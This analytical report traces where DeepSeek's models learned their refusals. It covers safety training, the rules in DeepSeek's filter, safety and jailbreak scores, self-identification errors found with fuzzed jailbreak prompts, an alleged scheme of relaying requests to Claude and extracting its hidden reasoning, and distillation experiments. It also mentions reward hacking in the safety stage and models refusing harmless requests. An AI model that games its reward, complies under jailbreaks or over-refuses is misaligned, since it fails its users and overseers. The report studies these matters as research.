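DeepSeek was training its models on human or automated preferences well before R1. For DeepSeek LLM, its first family of general models, the company used supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, according to the technical overview *The DeepSeek Series*. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one, without a separate reward model. A developer can teach refusals this way by marking the refusal as the better answer to a harmful request.

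R1's safety reward model is the best-documented part of DeepSeek's safety training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes it as a model that scores one answer at a time, and DeepSeek applied it to R1's written reasoning as well as the final reply. DeepSeek does not say whether people or a model applied the guidelines to produce the labels used to train it, although for helpfulness it names V3 as the judge and prints the prompt. The safety labels could have come from DeepSeek's staff, from V3 or from an outside model such as Claude.

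Even if DeepSeek's staff wrote every label, the reward model would probably not explain where R1's refusals first came from. If none of the 16 answers that R1 writes to a question is a refusal, reinforcement learning has no refusal to strengthen. When a model refuses a given request with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of its 16 answers is a refusal is

$$1 - (1-p)^{16}.$$

If a model refuses 10% of the time, the chance of at least one refusal among 16 sampled answers is about 81%. At a refusal rate of 1% the chance is about 15%, and at 0.1% it is less than 2%. Training could still favour cautious answers over reckless ones when none of the answers is a refusal, since a reward model can give them different scores. But the safety reward could strengthen an existing tendency to refuse much more easily than it could create one. R1 most likely acquired that tendency earlier, from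 V3's fine-tuning examples or from the web.

DeepSeek also kept the safety stage to 400 steps, because it found that more could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model. Each step in the first stage of reinforcement learning used 32 questions, and DeepSeek reports that it kept most settings the same in the second. At that rate, 400 steps would cover 12,800 questions. If DeepSeek drew these from its 66,000 helpfulness questions and 12,000 harmlessness questions in proportion to their numbers, about 2,000 would have been about harmlessness, and fewer if mathematics and code took up part of each step. That may be enough to adjust a model's refusals, but it is small compared with the rest of R1's training.

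### The rules in the filter

The rules for the filter in DeepSeek's official service are the clearest evidence that the company made its own decisions about safety. The R1 supplement prints the full prompt that V3 receives when it reviews a flagged conversation. Some of the prompt's eleven standards, including those against advice on weapons, drugs, fraud and self-harm, would fit any Western company's policy. Others look specific to a company that operates in China. One forbids instructions for bypassing network restrictions. Another requires V3 to reject answers that might stir up panic or social division, and gives predictions of a stock market crash within six months as an example. Answers must also comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations".

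DeepSeek's internal safety test is similar. Its staff divided safety into 28 topics, among them "cults and superstition", "threats to national security" and marriage ethics. They wrote 20 questions on each topic in Chinese, then translated them into English. A company that had simply adopted OpenAI's or Anthropic's idea of safety would have had little reason to write such a list.

However, the filter depends partly on DeepSeek's own models. A ban on "negative content" leaves much to V3's interpretation, which may come partly from Western models' answers. DeepSeek advises developers who run the published weights themselves to build a similar filter.

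### DeepSeek's own safety scores

DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 with and without the filter and compared them with four other models. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to the 1,120 questions in the internal test, first asked on their own and then combined with jailbreaks drawn from 2,232 templates. The last column gives the score on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where a higher score means safer answers.

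| System | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 35.0 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 89.3 |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 67.0 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 83.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 84.0 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% | 83.0 |

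DeepSeek counted every automatic refusal on HarmBench as safe, which slightly favours its filtered systems in the comparison with other companies' models. The figures for those models may also include the effects of their own filters. Only R1 and V3 can therefore be fairly compared on what the models themselves learned.

R1 was less safe than V3 on all three measures, even though both came from the same base model and R1 was trained with an explicit safety reward. R1 refused 5.6% of the plain questions, against 8.1% for V3, and jailbreaks worked on it more than twice as often. The R1 paper does not identify who or what wrote the answers used to fine-tune V3, the more cautious model. Whatever made V3 refuse seems to have had more effect than the part of R1's safety training that DeepSeek describes in detail.

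DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". This can be only part of the explanation, because in the internal test R1 without the filter gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of questions about illegal activity and 32.5% of those about harmful behaviour, compared with about 17% for V3 on both. DeepSeek writes that R1 handles questions about illegal activity exceptionally well, but its figures support this only for the filtered service, where the unsafe share falls to 6.6%.

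R1's reasoning was often less safe than its final answers. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning and scored only the answers, the unfiltered HarmBench result rose from 35.0 to 58.0. The model had evidently learned some caution in its replies to users without learning to keep harmful detail out of its reasoning. Training on refusals copied from another model's final answers could have this effect, as could DeepSeek's own training, most of which rewarded reasoning only for leading to correct solutions.

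#### An OpenAI model as the judge

DeepSeek used GPT-4o to judge whether answers were safe, both in the internal test and on HarmBench. For HarmBench, it had first tried a smaller Llama model as the judge but found the results unreliable. In the internal test, GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or refused, and DeepSeek reports that these labels matched human labels in more than 95% of a sample.

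DeepSeek therefore reports using an OpenAI model's judgement to test its models' safety, but not to train them. It describes the internal test as a way to monitor its models' overall safety. If its engineers also used the results to choose between versions of a model, GPT-4o's standards would have had some influence on what they released, but DeepSeek does not report doing this. At least part of the published evaluation came too late to affect the original R1, because DeepSeek took some of its public benchmark scores from the independent HELM website in April 2025, three months after the model's release.

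#### Comparing patterns of refusal

In these results, V3 refused 13.9% of questions about illegal activity, 9.5% of those about harmful behaviour, 2.5% of those about discrimination and 1.9% of those about ethics. GPT-4o's rates were roughly double, at 28.4%, 19.5%, 6.2% and 4.4%. Both models refused the four kinds of question in the same order of frequency, but so did Qwen2.5, so the order probably reflects which questions most plainly call for a refusal rather than a particular similarity between DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's.

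DeepSeek also translated the test into 50 languages. V3's average safety score of 75.3% was almost identical to GPT-4o's 75.2%, but the two models' scores differed widely in some languages. V3 did worst in Somali, where it scored about 50% and GPT-4o scored 71%. GPT-4o did worst in Tibetan, where it scored 51% and V3 scored 74%. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence of copying. The differences don't rule it out, because a model trained on GPT-4o's English answers would not necessarily share its weaknesses in Tibetan.

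### The teachers behind V3.2 and V4

In its model card for V4-Pro, DeepSeek says that the teachers in V4's on-policy distillation were specialist models developed through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a process it calls the "independent cultivation of domain-specific experts". This contradicts some websites, which state that the teachers were mostly American models.

The technical details also make closed American models impossible as direct teachers at this stage. DeepSeek chose to compare student and teacher across the whole vocabulary, as *DeepSeek-V4* explains, because estimates based only on the tokens the student actually wrote can be noisy and make training unstable. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how DeepSeek made this affordable. It loads each teacher's weights when needed and stores the teacher's last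 hidden state, the list of numbers $h_t$ that the final layer produces at position $t$. The teacher's probabilities can then be recalculated from its output matrix $W$:

$$q(\cdot \mid c_t) = \text{softmax}(W h_t).$$

Here softmax turns the scores for all tokens into probabilities. Storing $h_t$ takes much less space than storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but customers of a closed model receive neither $h_t$ nor $W$. An American model with published weights, such as Llama, could in principle serve as a teacher, though its different vocabulary would complicate the comparison. Nothing in the model card indicates that DeepSeek used such a model as a teacher.

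American models could still have influenced V4 at an earlier stage. DeepSeek fine-tuned each specialist on example answers before using it as a teacher. If some of those answers came from Claude, a specialist could have learned Claude's refusals from the text and passed them to V4 through its output probabilities, even though every teacher in the final step was DeepSeek's own model. NVIDIA's page for V4-Pro lists both the collection and the labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed".

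V3.2 raises the same problem. Kili Technology's *Data Story* describes the model's later training as distillation from specialist models, followed by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. This description of the distillation is of limited help unless we also know what DeepSeek trained the specialists on.

DeepSeek also uses its own models as judges more than it once did. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes on V4, explains that DeepSeek trained the model to evaluate answers as well as write them, which reduced the need for human labels. If V4 judges safety in this way, its standards come partly from its own earlier training, including any Western text that shaped it. The origin of a refusal then becomes harder to trace with each generation of models, even for DeepSeek.

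### How far DeepSeek's account can settle the question

Peer review made R1 unusually well documented for a leading commercial model. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to it (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). The referees' comments also led the company to add information on R1's safety and the kinds of data it had used.

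*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, an essay by the writer of a published critique of the R1 study, objects to opaque disclosure of the training data and to a limited safety evaluation. It also raises the possibility of contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test questions in training. DeepSeek concedes that variants of some test questions may have remained in its web data despite efforts to remove them. For refusals, the objection about disclosure is the most serious, because outside laboratories can check whether the paper's method produces a model that reasons well, but they cannot find out who wrote the 106,000 safety labels from a description of them.

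DeepSeek's account is more credible on some points than on others. The company had no obvious reason to invent the filter's rules or to publish a jailbreak figure as embarrassing as 85.9%, and anyone can check that figure by testing the published weights. Its statement that it did not copy OpenAI's reasoning examples is harder to accept on its word alone, because an admission would have caused legal and political trouble and no outsider can inspect the complete data. Still, the R1 paper supports the denial by giving a detailed and plausible alternative source for those examples.

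The documents show that DeepSeek made its own safety effort, with its own rules, tests and reward model. They don't show whether this effort produced the refusals in its models' weights, because it is still unknown who or what wrote V3's fine-tuning examples, the most likely place for a copied refusal to enter. DeepSeek could reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing the refusals in V3's fine-tuning set and identifying the person or model that wrote each one. Researchers could then compare their wording with that of Western models from the same period.

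## Traces of other models in what DeepSeek's models write

Anyone can check the text that DeepSeek's models write for signs of a teacher model, without access to the company's training data. The best-known sign appeared within days of V3's release in December 2024, when users noticed that the model often called itself ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* (2024) reproduced the error in its own tests. When asked for details, V3 identified itself as a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023. The article also reported that V3 answered questions about DeepSeek's API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model, with instructions for OpenAI's API.

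On December 27, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer counted how V3 identified itself in eight answers. It claimed to be ChatGPT in five and gave its correct name in the other three, according to the technology site Neowin. With so few answers, the true rate of claiming to be ChatGPT could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The three correct answers show that V3 could produce its own name, though not reliably.

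DeepSeek's chatbot also identified itself as ChatGPT in early 2025. A TechRadar headline reported that DeepSeek had "just insisted it's ChatGPT" and called this "all the proof I need". *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) records a fuller example from R1, which was given a short science fiction story about an AI named John and then asked about open-source contributors to its development. R1's written reasoning included a plan to explain that OpenAI had created it and a note that its core code was not open source. That note fits ChatGPT but not R1, whose weights anyone can download. R1 had therefore reproduced a consistent description of ChatGPT rather than just getting a name wrong.

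### How a model comes to name itself

A language model has no built-in record of who made it, so it answers a question about its name as it would any other question. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) explain in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* that a model relies on patterns from its general training text unless its developer teaches it otherwise.

Before fine-tuning, the base model learns from web text how AI assistants introduce themselves. By 2024, the web contained many such introductions, and a large share of them probably named ChatGPT or OpenAI. During supervised fine-tuning, the developer can make the right name more probable by adding examples in which the assistant gives it. A company that hosts the model can also state the name in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. If the developer adds few examples and the system prompt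 is missing, the model may give a name it learned from the web instead.

V3 might call itself ChatGPT for one of three reasons. DeepSeek may have deliberately collected GPT-4's answers and failed to remove some that named ChatGPT. It may have picked up such answers from web pages, as it says happened with some OpenAI answers. Or V3 may have been trained on few copied answers and produced the most common name for an AI assistant.

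The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the error occurs in distilled models than in others. With $D$ for deliberate distillation and $E$ for the error, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}.$$

If, for example, 60% of distilled models make the error and 40% of other models do, the first ratio on the right is 1.5, and someone who thought distillation was 50% likely should now put it at 60%. That is a much smaller change than TechRadar's headline implies.

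A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been trained on a Western model's outputs, since a careful company would delete every collected answer that contains the word "OpenAI". Microsoft's Phi-4 is a useful check because its developers deliberately trained it on GPT models' output. Lee and colleagues found that Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft, or a collaboration between Microsoft and OpenAI, as its developer, and that it did not have the highest error rate. They infer that Microsoft had deliberately prepared training data about the model's identity.

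Even if V3's error came from deliberate distillation, it would reveal little about V3's refusals, because the copied answers may not have included any. Conversely, a model could learn to refuse in GPT-4's style and still give its own name correctly. Deleting training examples that mention "OpenAI" would remove refusals that cite OpenAI's policies but keep the many that only apologize and say the assistant can't help.

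### Rival names in other companies' models

DeepSeek's models are far from the only ones to make this mistake. Li and colleagues collected these cases from before V3's release:

| Model | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | Google | Called itself Wenxin, Baidu's chatbot, when asked in Chinese |
| Bard | Google | Named Baidu as its developer in Chinese, and again when the user switched to English |
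| Spark | iFlytek | Appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and linked to OpenAI's page for programmers |
| Seed | ByteDance | Called itself GPT |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Called itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when queried through the API |

Google's two cases are the most instructive because Google had little reason to distil Baidu's chatbot. Gemini-Pro also made the mistake in Chinese, where web text about assistants would mention Baidu most often. Incidental exposure or guessing explains this better than deliberate copying. The reasoning in TechRadar's headline would instead imply that Google built Gemini on Baidu's model.

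iFlytek denied that Spark was a repackaged ChatGPT and blamed common training datasets that contain links to OpenAI. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every question about its identity with the same correct introduction. iFlytek had evidently corrected the answer, which it could do without replacing the rest of the training data. If a newer DeepSeek model names itself correctly, that likewise says little about where its other habits came from.

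Li and colleagues then looked for the error systematically. They asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions about its identity, often in a language other than the main one of the developer's country, and used another language model to classify the replies. Seven models (26%) gave at least one wrong answer of the kinds the researchers were looking for. Most of the errors were about who had created the model. The researchers stopped questioning a model after its first error, so 26% is the share of models that made any error and can't be compared with Beyer's five answers in eight. Some of the seven may also have been trained on a rival's output, in which case the rate among models that weren't is lower. The study tested an earlier DeepSeek model, with 236 billion parameters.

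The researchers attribute the confusion to hallucination, meaning that the models made false statements without having copied another model. They based this conclusion on a comparison between the confused models and the models they claimed to be, counting how often nouns, verbs and other parts of speech appeared in each model's answers and measuring the distance between the counts. Different versions of the same model had similar counts, while the confused models' counts were far from those of the models they claimed to be.

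This is good evidence that nobody was selling ChatGPT under a new name, but weak evidence against distillation, because a model fine-tuned on several thousand of GPT-4's answers could keep most of its own grammar. The measure was also unstable. DeepSeek's model and Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, looked alike on one set of questions and clearly different on another.

### Identity errors under jailbreaks

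Lee and colleagues tested V3 and R1 much harder. They wrote 25 questions about a model's developer, location and partners, translated them, and placed them inside jailbreak prompts. The program GPTFuzz rewrote the prompts over several rounds and kept the versions that produced contradictions. GPT-4o mini scored the replies by three standards. The loose score counts any conflict with the facts about the model. The strict score counts only false claims to be a known rival. The hard score also excludes prompts that contain identity-related words, such as a rival's name.

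V3 scored 34% on the loose standard, 25% on the strict one and 7% on the hard one. R1 scored 44%, 29% and 5%. GPTFuzz searches for prompts that cause errors, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. The drop between the strict and hard scores suggests that the prompt often supplied the false name, and many stock jailbreaks address the model as ChatGPT. Some of the drop may only reflect how many prompts the hard score excludes.

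The loose score is the least reliable of the three. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 82% of the judge's positive decisions about V3 under the loose standard and 96% under the strict one. One reply they list as a genuine error is a role-play in which V3 speaks under the label "ChatGPT" but correctly names DeepSeek as its developer.

The strict standard has a different limitation, because the judge's instructions mention only OpenAI, Anthropic, ChatGPT and Claude. If V3 had called itself Gemini or Wenxin, the strict score would not have counted the error. The test could therefore detect only teachers from the two companies that people already suspected.

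The most useful result comes from Lee and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5 and Llama base models before and after instruction training, which includes supervised fine-tuning. The table shows strict scores.

| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |
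| Qwen-Max | – | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 29% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show a higher degree of distillation than instruction-trained models. A simpler reading is that base models repeat text from the web, and that instruction training trains most of them to give their own name. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the web's role when they discuss the smallest Qwen model.

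V3 and R1 are finished assistants, but they scored about the same as the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. A model can therefore have an error rate of 25% to 29% without its developer deliberately collecting a rival's answers for fine-tuning. Later training almost eliminated the error in Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models and reduced it in Meta's, but V3 and R1 still made it often. Alibaba's closed model Qwen-Max had the same strict score as V3, and Lee and colleagues list both, together with Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, as the models with the most suspicious answers. Either DeepSeek's later training contained too few examples of the right name, or some of its examples contained the wrong one. DeepSeek did include "self-cognition" data in the fine-tuning set that R1 partly shared with V3, and publishing those examples would show which explanation is right.

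The researchers also checked whether the models were inventing facts. Some replies had mentioned a fictitious "PersonGPT", so they asked every model who had developed PersonGPT. Llama, Gemini and GPT models made up an answer, but DeepSeek's and the remaining models did not. This is slight evidence that DeepSeek's errors were not pure guesswork. However, it was a single question, and a model that declines to invent a developer for an unfamiliar product may still guess a familiar name for itself.

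### Similar answers without a common teacher

Names are easy to remove from training data, so Lee and colleagues also compared entire answers. They asked a dozen models questions from three collections. They then had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each answer resembled that of GPT-4o's August 2024 version in style, logical structure and content. V3 averaged 4.10, close to Alibaba's two Qwen models and well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B at 3.63.

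To check that distillation raises this score, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data for three passes. On a collection of difficult general requests called ArenaHard, its score rose from 3.55 after the first pass to 4.22 after the third. Distillation can therefore produce a high score. Whether a high score indicates distillation is a separate matter, and their own results for mathematics problems suggest that it often doesn't:

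| Model tested | Compared with | Relationship | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Earlier version of the same model | 4.31 |
| Phi-4 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Trained to learn from GPT output | 4.40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Not disclosed | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | Disputed | 4.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1-preview | Disputed | 4.68 |
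| OpenAI o1 | OpenAI o1-preview | Later version of the same model | 4.50 |
| R1 distilled Llama 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | Student and teacher | 3.78 |
| R1 distilled Llama 70B | OpenAI o1-preview | No direct link known | 3.76 |
| R1 distilled Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | Student and teacher | 3.77 |
| R1 distilled Qwen 32B | OpenAI o1-preview | No direct link known | 3.65 |

R1 scores 4.68 for similarity to o1-preview, higher than OpenAI's own later o1, but this doesn't show that R1 was trained on o1-preview's outputs. The models distilled from R1 score below 3.8 when compared with R1 itself, and the Llama version is almost as similar to o1-preview as it is to R1. Because the measure barely distinguishes a known teacher from another company's model, it can't be used to identify an unknown one.

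Skill is a likely reason for the high scores. A mathematics problem often has one right answer and only a few sensible ways to reach it, so two strong models tend to write similar solutions even if neither was trained on the other's output. V3's separate ratings for content and style fit this explanation. On the mathematics problems, V3 matched GPT-4o's content more closely than GPT-4o's own May version did, but it had the second-lowest style rating of the 11 models compared with the reference. Averaged over all three collections, V3 also shared fewer two-word sequences with GPT-4o than Mistral's, Microsoft's or Alibaba's models did. If V3 had been trained on a large amount of GPT-4o's ordinary prose, its wording would probably have been closer.

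At least one set of these finer ratings is probably a copying error. Lee and colleagues print the same figures, apart from rounding, for two of their three question collections, and those figures don't match the averages they report. The mathematics results come from the third collection.

A program that learns to recognise each model's style would address some of these problems, because vocabulary, phrasing and layout depend less on skill. To build such a classifier, researchers collect texts from several known models and train the program to tell them apart. For a new text $x$, it computes a score $s_k(x)$ for each of $K$ candidates and converts the scores to probabilities:

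$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)}}.$$

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, even if none of the candidate models wrote the text. A classifier trained only on Western models would therefore have to assign R1's writing to one of them, and might do so with high confidence, whether or not DeepSeek had trained on their outputs. Adding a "none of these" option would help. Researchers would also need to test the classifier on models whose teachers are known, such as the R1 distilled models, and on models that learned only from the web. Without those tests, a finding that most of R1's texts "look like OpenAI's" shows a resemblance but not its cause.

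### Refusals in another model's words

Lee and colleagues found one case of copied refusal wording, in Alibaba's Qwen-Max. When given their jailbreak prompts, the model often declined to play the suggested character and identified itself as Claude, "created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest". Claude's name appeared in 32% of the replies that counted as errors on the strict standard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused such prompts in nearly the same words. The researchers conclude that Qwen-Max had "significantly absorbed Claude's safety alignment mechanisms".

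This is better evidence than a wrong name alone, because the false name comes with Claude's way of refusing. It is also harder to explain by shared web data. Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models presumably learned from much of the same web text as Qwen-Max, but they mainly named GPT when they misidentified themselves. The difference suggests that Alibaba trained Qwen-Max on data containing Claude's answers, although it does not show whether Alibaba collected them itself. The phrase "safety alignment mechanisms" is too strong for this test, however. The prompts asked harmless questions inside a jailbreak, so the responses show how Qwen-Max turns down a role but reveal much less about which dangerous requests it would refuse.

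In the same study, Lee and colleagues print no refusals from V3 or R1. V3's printed replies either play the character it was given or answer the question, and one names OpenAI as its creator. R1's printed reply is a friendly answer. If V3 had learned many of GPT-4o's or Claude's refusals of such role-plays, one might expect it to decline at least as often as Qwen-Max seems to, but the few printed examples can't establish how often V3 declined.

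Neither Lee and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared how DeepSeek's models and their possible teachers refuse harmful requests. Researchers making that comparison would have to discount the most common phrases. "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" appears all over the web, and any developer could write it independently. A refusal in which V3 cites OpenAI's usage policies would be stronger evidence of distillation, because DeepSeek would have no reason to write one, but V3 could also have learned it from similar refusals that people have posted online.

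Shared mistakes would be the most useful evidence. Some models refuse harmless requests because of a single alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. If V3 and GPT-4o refused the same unusual set of harmless requests, and models from other developers did not, the two would probably share a source. The comparison should use V3's published weights, to avoid DeepSeek's filter, and several answers to each request, since models often vary in borderline cases. It should also include Western models released after V3, since V3 cannot have been trained on their outputs. If V3 resembles those models just as closely, the resemblance probably comes from the web or from common industry practice.

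### Requests that DeepSeek allegedly passed to Claude

All of these methods assume that DeepSeek's model wrote the text, which may not have been true for some users in 2026. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) alleges that DeepSeek secretly sent some customers' requests to Claude Opus and returned Claude's answers in place of its own model's.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified certain coding tools, including OpenCode and Anthropic's Claude Code, which programmers can connect to models from other companies. It tagged the users of these tools, relayed the requests of a selected group to Claude, and kept exchanges as training data. Anthropic says DeepSeek's customers were probably not told about this, and it makes a similar allegation against Moonshot.

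The report also describes how DeepSeek obtained Claude's hidden reasoning. Instead of the full reasoning, Claude's API returns a coded reference, called a signature, that lets Claude retrieve it later in the same conversation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek saved these signatures and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions. That text could include Claude's deliberation about whether to refuse, if the original request raised the question.

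Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026, about 80 times the total it reported in February. This figure covers all the distillation Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek in that period, and the company does not state how many exchanges were relayed customer requests. Shared infrastructure also complicates attribution. Anthropic found that some accounts it had linked to Alibaba were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

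Only Anthropic has the records behind the allegation. News coverage, such as a story carried by the radio station WDEZ, repeats Anthropic's account without adding evidence. The Chinese authorities seem to have taken the allegation seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people with knowledge of the matter who say China's internet regulator is investigating both companies over the alleged transfer of sensitive user data. The investigation does not confirm the allegation, but it differs from the embassy's blanket dismissals of earlier accusations.

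If Anthropic is right about the relaying, Claude produced some of the refusals that programmers attributed to DeepSeek in the summer of 2026. A model that introduced itself as Claude in a "DeepSeek" coding session may have been Claude. Such sessions are no evidence about what DeepSeek's models had learned. The relaying can't explain why V3 and R1 called themselves ChatGPT more than a year earlier, and it can't affect anyone who runs the published weights on their own computer.

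Safety tests through DeepSeek's paid interface are harder to judge. Single questions sent from an ordinary script probably didn't contain the text that DeepSeek allegedly searched for, but researchers who tested an agent through Claude Code or OpenCode could have measured Claude without knowing it. Running the same requests on the published weights would reveal a discrepancy, although other safety measures on DeepSeek's service could also cause one.

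The relayed requests may also have given DeepSeek a better source of refusals than its earlier prompts, because some customers' requests are sensitive. Anthropic mentions engineers who were building a tool for a Chinese police force to compare a person's movements with police records, but does not report whether Claude refused any part of that work. If DeepSeek stored such exchanges without filtering them, its training data would include any refusals Claude gave. The July exchanges came early enough for use in September's V4.1-Flash, but Anthropic does not link them to a particular model.

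## Experiments on whether a student learns to refuse from its teacher's answers

Controlled experiments avoid the uncertainty about training data because researchers choose the teacher, the data and the student, and can compare the student's refusals before and after training. Most of the students are small, with between 160 million and 14 billion parameters, compared with about 685 billion for R1. The results therefore indicate how refusals can spread, but they do not measure what happened at DeepSeek.

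### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

An early experiment suggested that a teacher's manner, including some of its caution, is easier to copy than its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA base models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. They gathered this data without sending requests to OpenAI, using about 50,000 conversations posted on the website ShareGPT, about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public chat servers.

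The students soon sounded like ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged that 57% of LLaMA's answers had an authoritative tone before training and 98% did after. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did too 13% of the time before training and 81% after. But the students did not gain ChatGPT's knowledge. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fell from 20% to 15% after training on the general conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31%. LLaMA scored 27% when the researchers instead trained it on a smaller set of about 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of the same kind of question.

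The students also became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. The researchers measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model to continue with offensive language. They concluded that the students had inherited ChatGPT's safety style and learned to abstain as it does. However, the result is only indirect evidence about refusals of harmful requests, because a model could use less offensive language and still explain how to commit fraud.

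This experiment resembles DeepSeek's situation in two ways. LLaMA was a base model with no refusal training, as was V3's base model before fine-tuning. The ChatGPT answers were also freely available, so DeepSeek could have done the same without an OpenAI account. However, Gudibande and colleagues deliberately collected the answers and fine-tuned on them. The answers would probably have had less effect if scattered through trillions of tokens of web text.

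### OpenAI's refusals in other companies' models

A more direct test used an OpenAI model to teach refusals to models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 safety-related prompts in ten languages. They fine-tuned the students on these answers with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complied. The rate for o1-mini itself was 3.1%.

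| Student | Before training | After training on all of o1-mini's answers | After training on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students complied more often after learning from a teacher that was safer than any of them. Llama's increase was too small to be statistically significant, but the other two increases persisted when the researchers repeated the training. Gemma's rate also rose to 19.8% when they trained all of its weights, so LoRA did not cause the increase. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion weights, became less safe too, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

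Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to o1-mini's more elaborate answers. Another model classified 57% of the answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, in which o1-mini engaged carefully with a sensitive subject, such as a controversial episode in history or a risky role-play. A student that imitates such answers may learn to discuss dangerous subjects without learning o1-mini's limits. The researchers also suspect that the students forgot some of their earlier training, because their scores on school mathematics problems fell by about 5 to 8 points.

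Training on only the simple refusals cut Llama's attack success rate to less than half its original level and Qwen's by almost a third. Gemma remained less safe than at the start, but the damage was much smaller. The reduced set contained only about 16,000 examples, so some of the improvement may have come from less training rather than from leaving out the boundary answers. The Llama and Qwen results still show that refusals can pass from an OpenAI model to another company's model through text alone, so DeepSeek would have needed only the text of such a model's answers.

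The effect varied by language. In Swahili and Javanese, which the training prompts did not include, Llama's attack success rate fell by about 3 points, whereas Qwen's answers became more intelligible and more of them were harmful. A student's refusals may therefore differ from its teacher's in languages missing from the training prompts.

All three students had already learned to refuse before the experiment, so the training could disrupt refusals as well as add them. V3's base model had not yet learned to refuse, so boundary answers would have had few refusals to disrupt. A mixed set of GPT answers might have made it safer, even though the same set made Gemma less safe.

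### Safety data exchanged between models

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) compared safety examples that a model writes for itself with examples from other teachers. They tell a model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then keep the responses that a separate safety classifier accepts. They train the model on these responses and its own answers to harmless prompts.

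To see whether such examples work across model families, they had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight R1 distilled model write training data for each other. They measured safety by averaging the rates of harmful answers on three tests with the rate of refusals on harmless prompts, so a lower score is better. The R1 distilled model's score fell by 14.3 points when it trained on Qwen3's data, but by only 8.0 when it trained on its own. However, training on the other model's data consistently harmed reasoning. Qwen3 lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy when it trained on the R1 distilled model's data.

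Lee, Park and colleagues also tested STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples in which a larger teacher model reasons from written policies before it answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers that three R1 distilled models gave on two tests, and the percentage of harmless prompts they refused, before and after training on this set. Lower is better on all three measures, unlike in DeepSeek's own HarmBench scores.

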